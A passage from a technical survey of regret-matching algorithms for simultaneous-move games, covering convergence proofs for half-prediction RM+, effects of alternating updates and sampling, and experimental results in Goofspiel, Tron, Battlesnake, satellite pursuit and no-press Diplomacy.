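Nguyen and colleagues fix this by counting each payoff comparison twice. The column player's strategy y(t) meets the row player's strategy x(t) and then, after the row player's next update, x(t+1). The row player's alternating regret is therefore

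max over a of Σ [2u(a, y(t)) − u(x(t), y(t)) − u(x(t+1), y(t))],

and the column player's is similar. When the two are added, the payoffs of the strategies played cancel except at the start and end. What remains is 2T times the duality gap of the average strategies, plus an error no larger than the payoff range.

The next step is to bound each player's alternating regret by a constant, plus a multiple of the squared changes in payoffs, minus a multiple of the squared changes in strategy. One player's payoffs change only when the other's strategy changes. With suitable multiples, the negative terms cancel the positive ones, which leaves a gap of order 1/T.

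IR-PRM+ satisfies this condition because its vector of totals never becomes shorter. With half-prediction RM+ the vector can become shorter, but Nguyen and colleagues found a corrected length that cannot decrease:

‖R(t)‖² − ½‖R(t) − R(t−1)‖².

Here R(t) is the vector of totals at the start of round t, and ‖R(t)‖ is its length. The correction subtracts half the squared size of the latest change. This quantity replaces the ordinary length in the proof, so the player need not calculate γ. The negative terms also help prove that the best round has a gap of order 1/√T and that the latest strategies converge to a single equilibrium. In concurrent work, Sullins and Kash proved the same rates for IR-PRM+ with last-payoff forecasts under both kinds of updates, and showed that its latest strategies approach the set of equilibria.

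### Why one half

If the player adds λ times the last regrets, λ = 0 gives RM+ and λ = 1 gives predictive RM+. Nguyen and colleagues prove that λ = 1/2 is the only fixed value that satisfies their condition for every bounded sequence of payoffs and any number of actions.

For λ above 1/2, they construct payoffs that shrink towards zero along with the totals, while the strategies repeat the same cycle. The strategies change by a fixed amount in each cycle, so the negative term in the condition grows without limit, but the alternating regret stays bounded. The idea for this construction came from a conversation with the AI model GPT-6 Astra. For λ below 1/2, they construct payoffs whose squared changes add up only to order log T, while the alternating regret grows like √T.

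Two players facing each other might never produce these sequences, so the sequences don't show that other values of λ fail in games. Experiments suggest that some do. Nguyen and colleagues compared λ = 1/2 with 0.0001, 0.01 and 1/3, each on a different game. With the smaller values, the average gap eventually shrank like 1/√T, and the latest strategies were still oscillating after a billion rounds. With λ = 1/2, the average gap shrank like 1/T, and the latest gap reached the limit of numerical precision. They chose these games to be difficult, and the one for λ = 1/3 has 177,702 actions per player. It is unknown whether some λ above 1/2 fails in a similar way.

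### A game in which taking turns decides the outcome

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the order of updates can determine whether half-prediction RM+ converges at all. Their game is rock, paper, scissors with a bad fourth action. The entries are the row player's payoffs:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
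| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **Fourth** | −4 | −3 | −3 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each. In ordinary rock, paper, scissors, they would start at this equilibrium and stay there. With the fourth action added, the average payoffs against the uniform starting strategy are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and −2.5, so both players move to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0) in round 2 and never use the fourth action again.

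If the players update simultaneously, the symmetry of the game keeps their strategies identical. They earn 0 in every round but stay away from the equilibrium, and the duality gap of their latest strategies eventually stays above any number less than 1/√3 ≈ 0.58. If they take turns updating, their latest strategies converge to the equilibrium.

But alternation alone does not guarantee fast convergence. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best action against the opponent's past moves. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, prove that with alternating updates, regret in matching pennies grows at least as fast as √T from almost all starting points. If fictitious play counts the latest payoffs twice, regret stays below a constant in every 2×2 game with a unique mixed equilibrium, even with simultaneous updates.

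### What remains unproved for alternating predictive RM+

Predictive RM+ with alternating updates is among the fastest methods in practice, but nobody has proved that its average, best or latest strategies converge to equilibrium, even in matrix games. The known 1/√T bound on each player's ordinary regret is not enough to prove convergence. With alternating updates, the two players' payoffs are evaluated at different pairs of strategies, so they do not cancel when the regrets are added.

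The proof for half-prediction RM+ does not apply here either, since λ = 1 violates its condition. Nguyen and colleagues cite another result showing that a player's alternating regret under predictive RM+ can grow like √T on some payoff sequences. A proof of a 1/T rate would therefore have to use the fact that the opponent follows the same rule. Such a rate remains plausible because the average gap in one 3×3 game shrank roughly like 1/T over a million rounds, although both players' vectors of totals became shorter.

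### Tests on 15 games and use in solvers

Nguyen and colleagues tested the rules inside CFR on 15 games with hidden information, including versions of poker, liar's dice, Goofspiel and Battleship. They measured how long each method took to reduce the exploitability of either the latest strategy or a weighted average to 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. All methods used alternating updates.

Half-prediction, full prediction, or both reached the target in 33 combinations of game and target. Half-prediction needed fewer iterations in 20 of these and more in 6, and the two tied in 7. In five-card Goofspiel, full prediction took 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as half-prediction. In a pursuit game, half-prediction was over a hundred times faster at the strictest target, but in Battleship full prediction took about 0.4 to 0.6 times as long as half-prediction.

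Half-prediction had the shortest running time of the six methods, alone or tied, in 14 of the 33 combinations. Prediction with λ = 1/3 was fastest in 10, even though it lacks a convergence proof and did badly in the specially chosen matrix game. IR-PRM+ was never fastest, partly because it calculates γ at every decision. A discounted version of CFR+ was fastest on parts of no-limit Texas hold'em but less consistent elsewhere. The convergence proofs for half-prediction cover matrix games, not these CFR experiments.

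The most famous solvers came before these proofs. Cepheus used CFR+, with alternating updates, to solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em almost perfectly in 2015. Libratus, which beat top professionals at the no-limit game, also used alternating updates. Obscuro, the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces, uses alternating predictive RM+ inside CFR. Nguyen and colleagues say no general guarantee exists for this combination.

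### When the payoffs are sampled

The 1/T and linear rates assume that after each round, players learn exactly what every action would have earned against the opponent's mixed strategy. Tree search, however, gets only noisy results from individual simulations.

Sampling can make the observed payoffs change between rounds even when neither player changes strategy. Suppose the column player in the 2×2 game always uses the equilibrium strategy (2/5, 3/5). The exact payoffs of Top and Bottom are then 1/5 each in every round. If the row player sees only the payoffs against the column player's sampled move, they are (2, −1) after Left and (−1, 1) after Right. The move differs from the previous one in 48% of rounds, and each time it does, the squared change in payoffs is 3² + 2² = 13. The average is therefore 6.24 per round, so the sum of squared changes grows in proportion to T. The proofs of the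 1/T rate rely on this sum staying bounded.

As Hart and Mas-Colell noted, no rule can guarantee a better rate than 1/√T when the players sample their moves. The 1/√T regret bounds for RM+ and its predictive versions hold for any bounded sequence of payoffs, including noisy ones. If the samples are correct on average and their variance is bounded, sampling adds another error of order 1/√T. The average strategies therefore still converge under simultaneous updates, but not at the faster rates. Forecasts also become less useful because the last sample may be a poor predictor of the next one.

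Resetting negative regret totals to zero can make RM+ more sensitive to sampling noise. Under plain RM, a poor action builds up a large negative total, which a few lucky samples do not erase. Under RM+ the total stays near zero, so one lucky sample can make the player choose the action again. Schmid and colleagues reported that reducing the noise with baselines made CFR+ work with sampling for the first time.

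## Measured performance in games and in learned search

A program with one second per move stops searching long before the convergence theorems apply, so only experiments can show which selection rule plays best. In 2016, Bošanský and colleagues compared regret matching (RM), Exp3, decoupled UCT, SM-OOS and several exact solvers. They used Goofspiel, Oshi-Zumo, Tron, randomly generated games and a pursuit game in which one player moves two units on a grid to catch the other's single unit. They measured exploitability on small versions of these games and had the programs play each other on large ones.

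### Exploitability in small games

Each sampling algorithm ran for up to 500 seconds. The table shows the two players' combined exploitability at the end of the run for two games scored only as a win, draw or loss. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, so the worst possible figure is 2.

| | Oshi-Zumo, 10 coins | Tron, 5 × 6 board |
|---|---|---|
| **SM-OOS** | 0.29 | Close to 0 |
| **RM** | Just over 1 | 0.05 |
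| **Exp3** | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| **UCT** | 1.50 | 0.68 |

SM-OOS converged fastest overall, although RM was almost as good in random games and in five-card Goofspiel when only the winner mattered. RM ran the most iterations per second in Goofspiel, about 260,000, compared with 200,000 for SM-OOS, 190,000 for UCT and 54,000 for Exp3.

The best exact solver was much faster than any of the sampling methods, solving the Oshi-Zumo game in 0.73 seconds. It first runs ordinary alpha-beta search twice, letting a different player move second each time, which gives an upper and a lower bound on a state's value. If the bounds agree, the state needs no mixed strategy. Otherwise, the solver starts with a few actions for each player and adds others only when they are best responses. In a pursuit game on a 5 × 5 grid with six moves each, it took less than three minutes, while plain backward induction took more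 than 13 hours. For games of this size, sampling is useful only for a rough early answer.

### Matches at one second per move

The large versions were Goofspiel with 13 cards, Oshi-Zumo with 50 coins, Tron on a 13 × 13 board, random games with 15 rounds and pursuit on a 10 × 10 grid. The exact solver could not reach the end of these games within a second, so it searched to a limited depth and scored the positions at that depth with a hand-written evaluation function. The sampling algorithms used random rollouts. In Oshi-Zumo and Tron, Bošanský and colleagues repeated the matches with the evaluation function in place of the rollouts.

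The next table gives RM's win percentage against each opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Each figure comes from at least 1,000 matches and has a margin of error of at most 3 percentage points.

| Game | Exact solver | SM-OOS | UCT | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | 74.1 | 52.5 | 50.3 | 58.9 |
| Random games | 48.7 | 57.5 | 44.3 | 57.1 |
| Oshi-Zumo, rollouts | 16.0 | 48.8 | 29.6 | 55.5 |
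| Oshi-Zumo, evaluation function | 38.3 | 56.4 | 28.9 | 41.3 |
| Tron, rollouts | 35.0 | 62.0 | 43.0 | 55.7 |
| Tron, evaluation function | 53.7 | 47.8 | 53.3 | 54.2 |

RM did best in Goofspiel, where no other sampling algorithm beat it. UCT was stronger in Oshi-Zumo, in random games and in Tron with rollouts. UCT was also the best pursuer in the pursuit-evasion game, catching non-random evaders in 38% to 47% of matches, compared with 18% to 25% for RM and 6% to 11% for SM-OOS.

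Bošanský and colleagues explain UCT's results in Oshi-Zumo and Tron by noting that these games rarely require a mixed strategy, so a rule that quickly settles on one good action wastes less time. This does not explain why UCT won in the random games, where players at equilibrium randomise in most states, even though it ran fewer iterations than any other sampling algorithm.

Exp3 was generally the weakest. With 50 possible bids in Oshi-Zumo, its slower updates allowed only about 2,500 iterations per second, a tenth as many as the others. It also has to rescale payoffs to between 0 and 1. When the players maximised points in Goofspiel, this rescaling made the differences between good actions very small, and Exp3 lost to RM by an average of 5 points.

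RM was easier to tune than UCT and Exp3. Its best exploration rate was between 0.1 and 0.3 in every game, whereas Exp3's ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 and UCT's best exploration constant ranged from 0.4 to 2. This helps in an unfamiliar game when there is no time for tuning. Giving every program five seconds per move instead of one reduced the differences between the sampling algorithms.

### Why the order changes between the two tests

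SM-OOS had the lowest exploitability in small games, but it was clearly weaker than RM in random games and in Tron with rollouts. Bošanský and colleagues found two reasons for this.

One difference between SM-OOS and RM is the variance of their regret estimates. At the root of 13-card Goofspiel, the measured variance was 27,000 to 33,000 for SM-OOS and 280 to 550 for RM. RM's stored averages may be out of date, which biases its estimates, but in a search of about 12,000 iterations this bias can do less harm than the noise in SM-OOS.

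A rough calculation shows why the problem is hard to see in small games. The standard error of an average is the square root of the ratio of the variance to the number of samples. With a variance of 33,000 and 12,600 iterations in one second, the standard error is 1.6. In five-card Goofspiel, SM-OOS had a variance of about 350 and ran 200,000 iterations per second, so its standard error after one second was only 0.04.

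The other reason is that many SM-OOS iterations leave the regrets at the root unchanged. The correction for exploration often reduces a simulation's result to zero, especially in long games. In Tron with rollouts, only about 1,000 of the 12,000 iterations per second changed the root regrets. The evaluation function shortens the simulations, and with it SM-OOS beat all three other sampling algorithms.

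Exploitability measures how a program performs against a best response. None of the programs in the matches could play one, so an exploitable program such as UCT could still win most of its games.

### Different searches inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero trains its neural network on the results of its own searches, so the choice of search affects both training and play. Mahlau and colleagues tested this in Battlesnake, which extends Tron with food, health and random events. They trained AlphaZero with several kinds of search, using 2,000 search iterations and five random seeds. Training took one day for the Tron version and two days each for the two-player and four-player versions with random events.

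They compared Monte Carlo tree search using decoupled UCT, Exp3 or RM with SM-OOS and with fixed-depth search. Fixed-depth search is backward induction that stops at a certain depth and uses the network's estimates as the values of the last states. Mahlau and colleagues solved the matrix game at each state either for a Nash equilibrium or for a logit equilibrium, in which every player chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

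e^(τu(a)).

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a against the other players' strategies, and τ, set to 10, controls how strongly the players favour better actions.

The trained programs then played against a program that combined decoupled UCT with a hand-written measure of how much of the board each snake controls. In Tron, RM and SM-OOS did best. Exp3 and fixed-depth search with a Nash equilibrium did worst, so Mahlau and colleagues left them out of the other games. In the two-player game with random events, fixed-depth search with a logit equilibrium won by a large margin. It also did best with four players, closely followed by decoupled UCT.

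They suggest that tree search loses its main advantage when players move at once. In chess it can concentrate on promising lines, but in a simultaneous game the best action depends on what the other players do at the same moment. The same problem should have hurt RM and SM-OOS in Tron, but both came out ahead there.

A logit equilibrium may also give the network a steadier target. Suppose two actions have estimated payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51. A best response puts all its probability on the second action, but a small error that reverses the estimates would move all of it to the first. The logit formula with τ = 10 gives the actions probabilities of 0.475 and 0.525, and the same error would only swap these two values. Mahlau and colleagues solved one Battlesnake position using the network from successive stages of training. The Nash probability of one move jumped between 0 and 1, while the logit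 probability changed much less. This helps to explain why the logit version beat the Nash version, but Mahlau and colleagues did not make the same comparison with RM.

The number of players may matter too. RM needs an average result for every joint action. If each of four snakes has three sensible moves, there are 81 joint actions, so 2,000 iterations provide about 25 results for each at the root. A node one level down then has only about 25 visits to fill its own 81-entry table.

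### Simultaneous AlphaZero

Simultaneous AlphaZero, which Becker and Sunberg posted in December 2025 and have since revised, uses regret matching at every node. It is designed for two-player zero-sum games with continuous states, such as the positions and speeds of two vehicles.

In each round of training, the program plays against itself and searches from every state it reaches. It then trains its networks to predict, from the state alone, three results of each search: the average payoff at the root, the players' average strategies and the average regret for each action. The next round of searches uses these predictions.

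The predicted values replace rollouts and also fill in the table of joint actions when the search adds a node, so the search does not have to try every joint action first. The new node starts from the predicted regrets and strategies.

Searching several moves ahead reduces the effect of errors in the predicted values. If every payoff in a matrix game changes by at most e, the value of the game also changes by at most e. Becker and Sunberg discount future payoffs, so the bound on the error is multiplied by the discount factor at each step up the tree. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a depth of five, for example, the error at the root of an exact search is at most 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 times the largest error at the leaves.

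Searching and fitting the network add error to the values in every round of training. If the added error is at most e per round, the largest error in the values eventually falls to at most about e/(1 − 0.77), or 4.4e. Becker and Sunberg's full theorem also accounts for training on a limited sample, but it assumes that the training states come from a fixed distribution, while the actual program takes them from its own games.

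### Carrying regrets over from earlier searches

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced regret transfer in 2014 for games that differ only in their payoffs. Their method recalculates the old regrets with the new payoffs and continues from there. Becker and Sunberg cannot do this exactly, because their network only estimates the old regrets. They use its estimates without recalculating them and give them a small weight.

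Suppose the old regrets came from T₁ rounds of regret matching, and the network estimates their averages as R̂(a). The new search starts with cumulative regrets of wT₁R̂(a), where w is the weight, and runs for T₂ more rounds. Let Δ be the payoff range, δ the largest change in any payoff between the games and ρ the largest error in the estimated average regrets. If each old round counts as w rounds, Becker and Sunberg prove that

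average regret ≤ Δ√|A| / √(wT₁ + T₂) + wT₁(2δ + ρ) / (wT₁ + T₂).

The bound requires the sum of the squared positive starting regrets to be at most wT₁|A|Δ². Its first term is the usual bound for regret matching, with wT₁ extra rounds. The second term accounts for using regrets from another game. It contains 2δ because a regret is the difference between two payoffs, each of which may have changed by δ.

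With three actions, a payoff range of 1, w = 1 and 64 rounds both before and after the transfer, the bound's first term falls from 0.217 to 0.153. The second term is (2δ + ρ)/2, so transfer improves the bound only if 2δ + ρ is less than about 0.13.

The final strategy includes the network's estimate of the old average strategy, which is another source of error. If the estimated probabilities are off by up to 0.05 in this example, the bound on the distance from equilibrium grows by 0.15.

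Becker and Sunberg tested transfer on a five-round pursuit game. Both methods ran 64 iterations of regret matching on the true game, but one started from the results of 64 earlier iterations on a version whose final payoffs could contain errors. Over 32 paired trials, exact transfer reduced the average NashConv from 0.251 to 0.150. Some of this gain comes from the earlier iterations, since doubling the number of iterations would reduce 0.251 to about 0.177 if the error fell like 1/√T.

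With correct payoffs, transfer still helped when the regrets and strategies contained errors of up to 0.1, but it did harm at 0.2. These errors mattered more than errors in the payoffs.

### Results in pursuit and satellite tracking

Becker and Sunberg then compared three versions of the program: one without a network, one that used only the predicted values, and one that also transferred regrets and strategies. Each search had 50 iterations. All three versions used regret matching, so the matches do not show whether another selection rule would have done better.

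In the pursuit game, an attacker tries to reach a goal while a defender tries to intercept the attacker, and each can steer left, right or straight ahead. In the satellite game, an observer tries to keep a target satellite in view. The observer's payoff is the signal-to-noise ratio of its sensor, and the target can hide behind the Earth or in the Earth's shadow. At each step, each satellite can speed up or slow down by 100 metres per second, or do neither.

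Each entry below is the average advantage of the version named first, with its standard error. The average covers both roles, with 1,000 games in each.

| Versions | Pursuit | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Values against no network | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 1.48 ± 0.34 |
| Values and transfer against no network | 0.60 ± 0.01 | 2.78 ± 0.34 |
| Values and transfer against values | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.73 ± 0.30 |

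The predicted values account for nearly all of the improvement in the pursuit game. In the satellite game, the effects differed between the roles, which the averages do not show. Against a target without a network, the observer scored 14.63 with no network, 11.42 with predicted values, and 13.97 with predicted values and transfer, so the values made the observer worse and transfer recovered most of the loss. The predicted values greatly helped the target, reducing the score of an observer without a network from 14.63 to 8.47, and adding transfer made almost no further difference.

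Transfer helped only with a small weight, such as the w = 0.025 in these matches. At that weight, regrets stored from 50-iteration searches count as just 1.25 iterations. They can still make a difference because regret matching depends on the ratios between regrets, so even tiny starting regrets replace the uniform strategy in the first iteration. With larger weights, the search relied too heavily on the network's rough estimates and played worse. Becker and Sunberg trained only one model for each game, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

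Becker and Sunberg contrast their method with a 2025 Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues. That program also improves a learned strategy during play and handles hidden information, but it makes only one update, so it cannot keep improving with more search.

### Seven players: no-press Diplomacy

Regret matching has also worked in Diplomacy, a seven-player game where it has no guarantee of finding a Nash equilibrium. Players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Only one player can win outright, by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres, but players usually need to support each other's units to make progress. In the no-press version, they cannot exchange messages.

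Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built SearchBot, a program that plays no-press Diplomacy. An action is a set of orders for all of a player's units, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ to choose from. SearchBot therefore uses a network trained on 46,148 human games to pick the most likely actions for each player, usually five for every unit the player has.

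The search looks only one turn ahead. To evaluate a joint action, SearchBot lets the network choose everyone's moves for another two or three turns and then estimate the final scores. With 50 actions per player, there would be about 780 billion joint actions, far too many to evaluate. In each iteration, SearchBot instead does the following:

1. It draws one action for each player from that player's regret-matching strategy.
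2. For each player, it evaluates all 50 actions against the actions drawn for the other six. This takes 350 evaluations in total.
3. It uses these payoffs to update the regrets in the usual way.

SearchBot evaluates every action on its list in every iteration, so it needs neither forced exploration nor a table of past results. It gives later iterations more weight and counts the latest one twice, like the predictive variants in the previous section. A search of 256 to 4,096 iterations took 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

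SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website and scored 26.6%, compared with 14.3% (one-seventh) for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 players. Two leading human players tried to exploit it by playing repeatedly against six copies. They scored 5.7% over 35 games, compared with 22.5% against the network without search.

A trained opponent did better, scoring at least 42% against six copies of a faster network that imitated SearchBot. Gray and colleagues lacked the resources to train an opponent against SearchBot itself, which they believe is much harder to exploit than the imitation.

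Another experiment shows that calculating an equilibrium made SearchBot harder to beat, though it scored lower against predictable opponents than a program without that calculation. Gray and colleagues built a program that chose the best response to the human-like network. Against six copies of that network, the program scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. But against six copies of SearchBot, the best-response program scored 11.1%, below the average of 14.3%.

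With seven players, regret matching guarantees only that the distribution of joint play over all iterations approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. SearchBot instead draws its move from its own strategy in the final iteration. Gray and colleagues chose this over the average strategy to avoid actions left over from early iterations. The classical guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies to average strategies, so it would not cover SearchBot's choice even in such a game. In the positions they tested, the average strategies came close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-turn game. Averaging the strategies from two separate searches came about as close, which suggests that the searches had found compatible equilibria.

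### What followed SearchBot

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) used the same sampled regret matching to train a program called DORA without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top human players. It was still exploitable, since a program trained to beat it won 90.5% of the time.

In the seven-player game, one DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, below average, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORAs from two separate training runs also did badly against each other, scoring 3.2% and 7.5%. Each group had apparently learned its own conventions about whom to support and where to attack. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can safely play their part of one equilibrium against an opponent's part of another, but this guarantee doesn't hold with seven players, and such combinations can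 do badly.

Later programs kept the one-turn search but pushed its choices toward human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) replaced regret matching with exponential weights and a penalty for departing from a network that imitates people. The resulting program predicted human moves as accurately as the network did and scored much higher.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a similar penalty during training as well. In games among a mixed group of programs, two versions of their program, Diplodocus, scored 28% and 29%, DORA scored 13%, and the original SearchBot scored 7%. SearchBot used an older network, so the search alone does not explain its lower score. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, the two versions of Diplodocus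 ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd.
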